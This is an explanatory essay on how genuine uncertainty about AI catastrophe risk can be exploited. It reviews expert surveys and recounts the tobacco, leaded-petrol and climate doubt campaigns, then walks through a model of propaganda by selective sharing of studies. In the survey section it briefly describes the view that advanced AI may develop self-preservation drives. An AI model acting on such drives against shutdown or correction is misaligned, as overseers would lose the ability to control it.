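# Communicating genuine uncertainty about AI risk when doubt can be exploited

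## What is uncertain about AI catastrophe, and what does exploiting doubt mean?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass deaths, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. None has happened, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. Some think the idea is too speculative to assign a probability. The disagreement matters politically because governments are deciding how closely to oversee AI companies, and other industries, most famously tobacco, have used doubts about the science to delay regulation. Researchers owe the public an honest account of what they don't know, but anyone who profits from delay can use that account to argue for it.

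Katja Grace runs the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers on the subject. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her research group's defence of the survey's methods, she listed its most serious weaknesses, the first being that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". Suppose a lobbyist who opposes a bill on safety testing copies those three words into a briefing for legislators, under the line "there is no evidence that AI is dangerous". The quotation is accurate, but its meaning has changed. Grace was describing how far researchers' guesses vary with the person and the wording of the question, and elsewhere in the piece she argued that the guesses still matter because they show that confidence in AI's safety was misplaced. The lobbyist has presented her uncertainty as an absence of evidence, and has quietly raised the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be before someone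 accepts a claim or takes an action) so that expert judgement no longer counts as evidence at all.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogue arguments against worrying about AI in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where the lobbyist's inference has its own heading, "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They are hardly neutral, since they sort the sceptics' arguments by the type of mistake they see in each. Not knowing whether something is dangerous doesn't prove that it is, either. What a government should do when it doesn't know is a separate and harder question, because it needs evidence to act, but clear evidence may come too late. Policy writers call this the evidence dilemma.

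### Four things called "uncertainty"

Part of the uncertainty comes from missing data. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and researchers still poorly understand the inner workings of present systems. More research should reduce this part of the uncertainty.

Even complete data on today's systems would leave the future uncertain. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a very similar survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the date was 2060. It had moved by only one year over the previous six years. A forecast that can shift by 13 years in a single year is an unreliable guide to the decades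 it covers.

Experts who have seen much the same evidence also disagree. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, lists their personal estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI as under 0.01% for LeCun, 10 to 20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, puts it at 99.9%. Looking up a fact is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

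People also disagree about what the question means, which better wording may resolve but better data will not. Some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean permanent loss of control. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to Grace's 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that asking in this way promotes the idea the survey is supposed to measure. Grace partly agrees, conceding that some of her respondents had harms other than extinction in mind, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

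### What the surveys found

The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked a standing panel of AI experts for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the medians were 1% and 10%.

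That threshold is high, and it leaves out a loss of human control in which few people die. The institute also asked how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts who disagree about the end of civilisation still tend to expect a serious accident. Some on the panel expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

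The figure most often heard in public debate comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk of something as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. Many individual respondents were also uncertain. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists saw the same chance of an extremely good one. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an estimate of about one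 in three from their experts, but it covered any outcome "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, which is a much broader category.

Asking researchers what worries them most gives a different picture of the field from asking them for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey of researchers who had published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024. The survey asked for no probabilities, but it included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 written answers, about 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. The team reads this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate, and as far as priorities go it is one. It does not contradict the 5% median, because someone can put a one-in-twenty chance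 on disaster and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% figure also depends a little on the coding, which put worries about "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) in separate categories.

Each team criticises the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that probability questions hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs Grace's survey. Grace replies that about 15% of the people she invited took part, against about 4% for O'Donovan's survey, and that her invitations did not mention risk. The 4% figure is fair. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the 99,516 invitations. Grace also found the same 5% median among respondents who had given the subject little or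 no thought, so it is hard to attribute the result to worried people volunteering.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why experts differ in their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, known informally as "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A fair number must therefore hold both views, which are compatible. Opinions fell into two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, it is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation.

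Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. This is a basic argument in AI safety that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew such terms were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation is weak (−0.23) and people may just as easily read the literature because they are already concerned. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their views barely changed. A sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence may still have good reasons for doubt.

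### Why a median is not a frequency

An actuary who gives a driver a 5% chance of crashing bases that number on crashes among thousands of similar drivers. The survey's 5% chance of extinction is not based on any such count. It is the median answer, meaning that half the respondents wrote 5% or more and half wrote 5% or less. People often confuse likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, with confidence, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. The survey figure is a likelihood that deserves low confidence, and quoting it without saying so makes it sound like a measurement.

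Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace's survey asked one random group of respondents for the chance that AI advances of any kind cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this happens through human inability to control advanced AI, even though the first question already includes that outcome. On timing, the survey's 50% date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation, though the two are close to being the same event. Grace also discusses a 2023 experiment in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower. She doubts that the effect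 would hold up, because it has been found only once and people who have thought hard about AI do not give lower numbers than those who have not. Her doubts are reasonable, but they leave open which way of asking comes closer to what people believe.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an evening on the subject at Harvard. Their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers'. Agreement doesn't make an estimate right either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median was 10%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower band than among human experts. Models that learned from much the same text would be expected to agree whether or not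 the text was right. A figure from a single researcher, such as the one in McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, is one person's judgement, however senior that person is.

The rival survey teams agree more about the limits of expert forecasts than their dispute suggests. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, O'Donovan's group values expert views for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk and claims no predictive power for them.

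### Genuine uncertainty, manufactured doubt and politicised scepticism

Genuine uncertainty is the doubt that remains after someone has weighed the available evidence in good faith. Most of the doubt in the surveys looks genuine. Optimists who report a sizeable chance of disaster, and pessimists who report a sizeable chance of great benefit, do not seem to be promoting a position.

Manufactured doubt is doubt that an interested party creates or enlarges to prevent or delay action. The doubt being enlarged can be genuine, as it was in the lobbyist's briefing. A conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could bias a judgement, is a reason to examine someone's doubts more closely, but it does not show that the doubts are false or insincere. It can bias a warning as easily as a reassurance.

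The distinction most relevant to AI comes from *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum separates intellectual scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), which seeks a better understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which a person voices in public to achieve something else. Politicised scepticism is broader than manufactured doubt. It could come from a company trying to avoid regulation or an academic trying to protect a field's reputation and funding.

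Baum warned that the line between sincere and strategic scepticism is often unclear, because one statement can have both motives. AI has been through several "winters", when funding fell after inflated promises weren't met. A computer scientist who remembers one may sincerely believe that superintelligence is remote and may also want to spare the field further embarrassment. No outsider can weigh those motives against each other. Even Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who are impatient with sceptics, decline to judge whether any particular argument hides an ulterior motive. An outsider can, however, check whether someone quoting a statement kept its likelihood, its confidence and the question it answered. Baum added that honest scepticism can serve other people's dishonest purposes, so the person exploiting it may have no connection to the sceptic.

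In 2018 Baum found that scepticism about AI risk was mostly not being used as a political tool, and certainly not on the scale of scepticism about climate change. There were no advertising campaigns and few attacks on the scholars who raised concerns. He did see hints of political use among academics guarding their field, public intellectuals defending a story of progress, and technology executives with a reason to avoid regulation. He took no side on whether the sceptics were right.

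In 2018, eight years before the political campaigns of 2026, Baum warned that doubt about superintelligence could become politicised and, if it did, could work better than doubt about tobacco or the climate had. Many of the relevant experts build the technology, so they and their employers have a stake in avoiding restrictions. Scepticism is well established in mainstream computer science, so a campaign could find persuasive voices without paying for them. Some of the companies also run the platforms through which the public gets its information. The uncertainty is also hard to resolve. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, whereas projections about AI depend on complex notions of intelligence, so Baum thought scientists were less likely to reach a consensus that could dampen a campaign. He added that companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible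 and so escape regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

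## How did tobacco, lead and fossil fuel companies turn uncertainty into delay?

The history of doubt about tobacco and the climate, which Baum compared with doubt about AI, is unusually well documented. Lawsuits and leaks have made many of the companies' memos public, so anyone can compare what company scientists told their managers with what the companies told everyone else in the same years. The memos show plenty of deceit, but they also show that much of the doubt was honest when the companies began using it.

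### Tobacco: an open question for forty years

On 15 December 1953 the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they thought two studies linking smoking to lung cancer could destroy their industry. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose staff described the cancer link in a memo nine days later as "a serious problem of public relations". John Hill, the firm's president, thought denying the facts would look self-interested. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he advised the companies to demand more science and build up a controversy, so that people would think the question was still unsettled.

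The companies also agreed not to compete on safety. According to a Hill & Knowlton memo, none would claim that a special filter or a longer cigarette made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". That detail comes from the US Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, which summarises the findings of Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The brief is one side's account, written to win an appeal, but it cites Kessler's numbered findings throughout, and the appeals court upheld the main parts of her ruling in 2009.

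On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies ran *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement, in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They acknowledged that doctors of professional standing had carried out the new experiments on mice, but said that lung cancer had many possible causes and that the authorities did not agree on which was to blame. They claimed that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics could just as easily point to other features of modern life. The companies promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with advisers "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

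Some of this was fair in 1954. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of January 1964. However, the companies also declared that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", although, as Kessler found, they had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In 1958 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that evidence was building that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer. By 1962 scientists at R. J. Reynolds judged the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

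After the Surgeon General's report, little genuine uncertainty remained, but the campaign continued. Philip Morris staff conceded internally that there was "little basis for disputing the findings", yet in 1967 the company's general counsel said publicly that nobody had found any ingredient in tobacco or smoke that causes human disease.

The best-known document of the period is a proposal written at another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, for answering the industry's critics in cigarette advertisements. Most accounts date it to 1969, though the Justice Department dates it to 1967. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author added that doubt was also the means of "establishing a controversy", which would give the industry an opening to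 present what the author called the real facts. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying and publicity arm, described nearly twenty years of the same strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to SourceWatch. The cigarette makers paid the institute more than $600 million between 1958 and 1999.

S. J. Green, who ran research and development at British American Tobacco and sat on its board, sharply criticized the strategy in a 1976 essay. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality half a century ago* (Glantz, 2026) reprints parts of it. Green thought lawyers were setting the industry's scientific position. Admitting that smoking causes disease in general would make it harder for a company to fight a lawsuit from a particular smoker, so the companies admitted nothing. He wrote that the industry had "retreated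 behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'", although such proof had "never been required as a basis for action" in law or politics.

Green also saw that evidence from large groups can show that smoking raises the rate of a disease but cannot show that it caused one particular person's illness. He thought the group evidence was enough for social policy. The companies kept making the true point about individuals and let the public confuse it with a claim about smoking in general. Brown & Williamson still wrote on its website in 2000 that it knew of no way to verify that smoking had caused "any particular person's adverse health". In 2002 the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company doubted that its cigarettes had ever made any individual smoker ill.

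Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections appeared in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, more than sixty years after the "Frank Statement".

### Leaded petrol: prove the harm first

In February 1923, American companies started selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. Workers who handled the concentrated fluid soon began to die. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, later put the number of deaths at 11 to 15 and said the victims died in a terrible form of insanity. The makers halted sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for the same month.

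Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to study the hazard, shaped its outcome. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes his argument. Kehoe said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists", but that until then nobody should give up such a useful material because of an opinion.

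Kehoe's rule was partly reasonable, but it put the risk on the public while researchers looked for evidence. Touart, a New York hospital doctor who had treated poisoned workers, proposed the opposite rule, which would keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Both men were arguing from the same thin evidence, which could not yet prove either harm or safety, so the rule the conference chose would decide whether the petrol could be sold.

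Honesty on the public health side helped Kehoe. The experts who feared leaded petrol had few data on what exhaust fumes did to ordinary people, and most of the figures before the conference came from industry or from studies it had sponsored. Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia University, wanted the halt in sales to continue, but he began by conceding that officials could not justify acting until the laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive. Kehoe also told the meeting that his own data were not conclusive in any way, but under his rule this admission did not weaken his side's case.

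The Surgeon General then appointed seven specialists to investigate. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, reported after about seven months that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. They cautioned that they had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create conditions that made leaded petrol more dangerous, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body led to chronic disease. They therefore insisted that the investigation continue.

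Public research on leaded petrol lapsed after the US Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies. According to Nriagu, the public heard that leaded petrol was safe. The companies built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid nearly all his salary. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with the manufacturers' money.

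Kehoe had found lead in people with no known exposure and concluded that a certain amount was normal. The main scientific challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1965 he used geochemical evidence to estimate that the average American carried at least 100 times the natural level of lead. Kehoe's "normal" subjects had been exposed to industrial lead like everyone else. Critics at the 1925 conference had already suspected a problem with a comparison group that carried so much lead, but it took four decades for someone outside the industry to produce the measurements.

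Even then the industry's defence changed little. In 1975 Cole, an industry defender, admitted that science could not yet measure every effect of lead, but argued that such gaps called for more research and were "not a reason for stringent restrictions". The Environmental Protection Agency all but banned leaded petrol in 1986, and American service stations had stopped selling it by the end of 1995, according to the Ohio History Connection. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reckons that putting lead into petrol took two years and removing it took sixty. Nriagu estimates that American cars burned more than 6 million tons of lead between 1926 and 1985.

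### Fossil fuels: making uncertainty the message

Exxon's scientists understood the greenhouse effect early. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at the company, told its top managers that people were most likely to alter the climate through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, according to records that reporters at Inside Climate News found in 2015. A year after the briefing, Black wrote that the world might have five to ten years before it faced hard decisions about energy. Exxon later built its own climate models. In 2023 the climate-disinformation researcher Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues compared the company's projections with what had happened since and found that most were accurate.

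In public, however, the industry cast doubt on the science. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that in 1988 and 1989 Exxon planned to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1991, coal companies and electric utilities planned to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the World Petroleum Congress in 1997 that global warming was not happening, and that oil and gas would have nothing to do with it if it were.

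The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* was leaked in April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Staff from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern had worked on it with conservative and libertarian groups, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*. They wanted a majority of Americans to recognise that "significant uncertainties exist in climate science", and planned to measure public opinion before and during the campaign. They would declare victory when recognising the uncertainties had become part of the "conventional wisdom" and people who supported Kyoto on the basis of existing science appeared "out of touch with reality".

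The planners could cast doubt without asking the public to believe anything false, because climate scientists openly reported their uncertainty. The standard estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and it had barely changed since 1979. The planners left out that even the low end of that range meant substantial warming. The plan is good evidence of what they intended, but it doesn't show how much of it they carried out after the leak.

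Four years later, in a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz gave Republican politicians similar advice. He wrote that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming and would change their views if they came to think the science was settled, so Republicans should keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He added that the scientific debate was closing against them but had not yet closed. Because Luntz was advising a political party, by then the argument no longer depended on the industry that had paid to develop it. In 2019 he told a committee of senators that he had been wrong.

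The delay that doubt caused is harder to measure for climate than for lead, because no single ban marks its end. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and it has never put a national cap on carbon emissions.

### The moves they had in common

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the links between these campaigns in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They follow a few physicists who used their scientific standing to cast doubt on issues including second-hand smoke, acid rain, climate change and the ozone layer, although governments still agreed a treaty on ozone. The most prominent was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who helped R. J. Reynolds distribute research money and later became a leading climate sceptic. Oreskes and Conway argue that the physicists were motivated mainly by a Cold War fear of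 government regulation, and much less by money. If so, some of the doubt was both sincere and political, as Baum suspected doubt about AI could be.

Six moves recur across the three industries, and each of them needed something true to work with.

Kehoe openly raised the standard of proof. The tobacco companies raised it by asking for proof about individual smokers when the question was about smoking in general. Both drew on honest statements that a statistical association does not by itself prove a cause and that officials should act on evidence. Emerson's concession in 1925 is the clearest example of a careful expert giving the other side its argument.

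**Tobacco companies funded real research as a distraction.** By 1968 the Tobacco Institute could boast that the industry had supported more than 300 independent health studies. Some of the scientists' work was presumably good, but Philip Morris admitted in a 1970 memo that it was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. Lawyers directed some of the projects. Later, when second-hand smoke became the issue, an industry body paid for studies designed to make it look like a minor part of indoor air pollution. This strategy exploited scientists' habit of ending nearly every paper by saying that more research is needed.

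**Attacking single studies.** In 1981 a study of more than 90,000 non-smoking Japanese women found that the wives of heavy smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. The Tobacco Institute announced that a mathematical error invalidated the result. Its own consultant told it that the study was right and the claim was wrong, but it published the claim anyway, in a campaign that reached more than 56 million people. The attack relied on the fact that a single study can be mistaken, which any epidemiologist would accept.

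David Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2009 to 2017, has shown how this became a business. His book *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), which takes its title from the Brown & Williamson memo, describes what he calls product defence firms, consultancies that companies hire when a regulator or a lawsuit threatens a product. The firm's scientists obtain the data behind a study that found harm, reanalyse them with different groupings or assumptions until the apparent harm shrinks or disappears, and publish the result. Reanalysis is a normal part of science and sometimes exposes errors, so a regulator who sees two conflicting papers may have no quick way to tell an honest check from a commissioned one.

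**Companies presented a few dissenters as half the field.** The Tobacco Institute advised that a headline should call out "Controversy! Contradiction! Other factors! Unknowns!" In 1990 it attacked a draft government assessment of second-hand smoke by citing "a prestigious panel of scientists" at a McGill University symposium, without mentioning that the industry had paid for and managed the symposium. AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats* reports that the petroleum institute's plan also relied on playing up "both sides". The tactic used a true statement, that scientists disagree. They did disagree about smoking in 1954, and some will always disagree about almost anything, so the number on each side matters more than the fact that there are two sides.

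**Quoting scientists' own caveats** can mislead even when the caveats accurately describe what a study could not establish. The 1998 climate plan relied on this tactic, and so did the popular reading of the 1926 report on leaded petrol, which turned "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel into a finding that it was safe. The European Environment Agency describes a subtler version, in which researchers often call a study negative because it found no statistically significant hazard. Readers take that as evidence that the hazard is absent, though the study may have been too small to detect it.

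**Attacking individuals.** When the Surgeon General reported on smoking in 1972, the Tobacco Institute replied that health officials "may knowingly mislead the American public". Patterson lost research contracts with ties to the lead industry, and someone pressed his head of department to fire him, according to the Athens Science Observer. In 1996 Seitz accused the scientists who wrote a United Nations climate report of deception because one chapter had changed after a meeting in Madrid. The chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, had revised it in response to reviewers' comments, as the rules required. Opponents of climate policy later used leaked emails and information requests in much the same way. These attacks exploit scientists' openness about revising their work and making judgements.

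In each of these moves, the honest statement applied only within some limit, such as a time, a kind of evidence or a particular question, and the company dropped the limit. The "Frank Statement" was most accurate in reporting the disagreement that existed in 1954, but tobacco companies kept reporting it for decades after it had ended.

### Does this history blame the companies for too much?

In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues examined how the Tobacco Industry Research Committee reviewed the published research on smoking between 1954 and 1964. Critics had dismissed the committee as a public relations front. Although the committee had a bad purpose, the team used methods from health services research and found that its reviews were "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased".

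*Merchants of Doubt* has drawn a related complaint, that it treats sincere dissent as bad faith. An essay in *Facts vs. Passion*, published by the National Association of Scholars, a conservative-leaning American academic group, uses second-hand smoke as its example. The essay argues that any effect on death rates would be modest and would appear only after years, and that nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question because it would expose people to something that might make them ill. A person could therefore doubt the effect in good faith, and the essay faults Oreskes and Conway for giving that difficulty too little weight.

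The complaint is fair to some of the doubters, but it is a much weaker defence of the companies. The reviews that Forster and colleagues studied end in 1964, the year in which Kessler dates the scientific consensus, so they have no bearing on the decades of denial that followed. Even before 1964, a fair summary of a divided literature was useful to a publicity department that wanted to stress the division. Philip Morris had its own evidence on second-hand smoke. In 1982, scientists at a German laboratory it had bought in 1970 reported that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette was more toxic to rats than the smoke a smoker inhales. Of 106 company studies listed in a 1994 status report, only the four with results that suited the industry had been published. Academics who read the journals and honestly doubted the danger did so partly because of this selective disclosure, which had kept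 the company's other findings out of print.

Doubt may have caused less delay than historians suppose. In 1925 the Surgeon General opened the lead conference by pointing out that no federal law would let his service act against tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful. Nriagu, a harsh critic of Kehoe, still thinks that the money already invested and the era's faith in industrial progress made the outcome inevitable. Cutting carbon emissions is expensive, and many voters might have resisted it however certain the science. Exxon seems to have thought similarly, since a 1989 strategy memo advised putting more emphasis on "costs/political realities".

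The tobacco companies eventually made a version of this argument in court. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford University, told a symposium in 2007 that they were defending lawsuits by claiming that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, though no one had proof. Smokers who fell ill would then have only themselves to blame. He calls this rewriting history in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The claim is hard to reconcile with the money the companies spent persuading smokers that the question was open. That spending shows that they expected doubt to work, but not how much effect it had. Nobody knows, for instance, how many of the sixty years that lead stayed in American petrol were due to doubt and how many to money and weak law, because we can't observe what would have happened without the campaigns.

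## How can doubt spread when nobody lies?

Nobody can rerun history without the tobacco campaign, but *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a community of scientists with and without a propagandist and compares what policymakers end up believing. The propagandist never fakes a result or bribes a scientist, and only chooses which genuine results to pass on. In many of the simulations, that was enough to leave policymakers nearly certain of something the scientists knew to be false.

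### Choosing among true results

The simulated scientists compare an old treatment with a new one. They know that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, those who lean towards the new treatment try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their contacts, who revise their beliefs. Those who lean the other way keep using the old treatment and learn nothing new from it. The simulation stops once all of them have given up on the new treatment or all are more than 99% sure that it is better.

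Policymakers don't run experiments. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn by listening to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, picks out those in which the new treatment happened to do badly, and sends them to all the policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. They examined what the policymakers believed in the cases where the scientists had reached the right answer.

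Everyone in the model learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The rule is easier to follow with a question about harm. Suppose a noisy safety test gives a warning in 55% of trials if a product is harmful and in 45% if it is harmless. Each warning then multiplies the odds that the product is harmful by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each trial without a warning divides them by the same number. After a study with k warnings in n trials:

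new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(2k − n)

Six warnings in ten trials multiply the odds by about 1.49, five leave them unchanged, and four multiply them by about 0.67.

Suppose the product is harmful, and honest researchers run 1,000 trials between them. By chance, some studies will find warnings in fewer than half their trials and wrongly suggest that it is safe. How many do so depends on how the researchers divide the trials into studies.

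| Trials in each study | Chance that a study points the wrong way | Studies in 1,000 trials | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.2% | 100 | 26 |
| 100 | 13.5% | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1 | almost certainly none |

If researchers ran 100 studies of ten trials each, a propagandist who wanted the product to look safe would have 26 genuine studies to share. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the product is harmful and sees only those 26. If each study found four warnings, it would multiply the odds of harm by 0.669, and together they would reduce the odds to about 1 to 34,000. But some of the 26 would have found only two or three warnings. The average would be about 3.5, which lowers the odds to around 1 to 7 million. Someone who read all 100 studies would typically see about 550 warnings in 1,000 trials and put the odds at roughly 500 million to 1 that the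 product is harmful.

The reader mistakenly treats 26 selected studies as if they were the only ones. If the propagandist had mentioned that there were 100, the same 26 would have been evidence of harm, since a harmless product would have produced about 50 studies like them. Even without the results of the other 74, the odds would have been about 250,000 to 1 in favour of harm.

The model's policymakers also hear directly from some scientists, which pulls them back towards the truth. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war between science and industry. With the probabilities above and ten trials per study, the updating rule implies that a policymaker must hear directly from about four in five of the scientists for the two pulls to cancel. With 100 trials per study, about one in twelve would be enough.

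In the simulations, policymakers were easier to mislead when the true effect was small, when the studies were small, and when they listened to few scientists. A bigger scientific community could also leave them worse off. If policymakers can listen to only ten scientists, each additional scientist gives the propagandist more misleading chance results to pass on, while policymakers still hear from only ten. Long debates could also do damage, because when the propagandist has more influence on policymakers than the scientists do, each extra round takes policymakers further from the truth. By contrast, earlier work on such models had found that scientists often do better when they are slow to agree, because a run of unlucky results can lead a close-knit community to the wrong answer.

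Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist with a research budget who runs experiments exactly as the scientists do but publishes only the convenient results, a strategy they call biased production. The propagandist always did best by splitting the budget into the smallest possible studies. In the extreme case, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed, so that it seemed never to work. But passing on other people's results often worked better than producing new ones, especially when many scientists were studying a hard problem. It also costs less and arouses less suspicion.

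A company could fund independent researchers whose methods already tend to give the answers it likes. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection. Their example is a class of heart drugs. Industry funded studies that measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which they did, but not studies that counted deaths. When researchers did count deaths, they found that the drugs substantially raised the risk of dying.

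A reporter can mislead the public in a similar way without meaning to. In another version of the model, a journalist who wanted to be fair passed on one result from each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but they never did better than when the journalist picked two results at random, and they often moved much more slowly.

### Small, noisy AI evaluations

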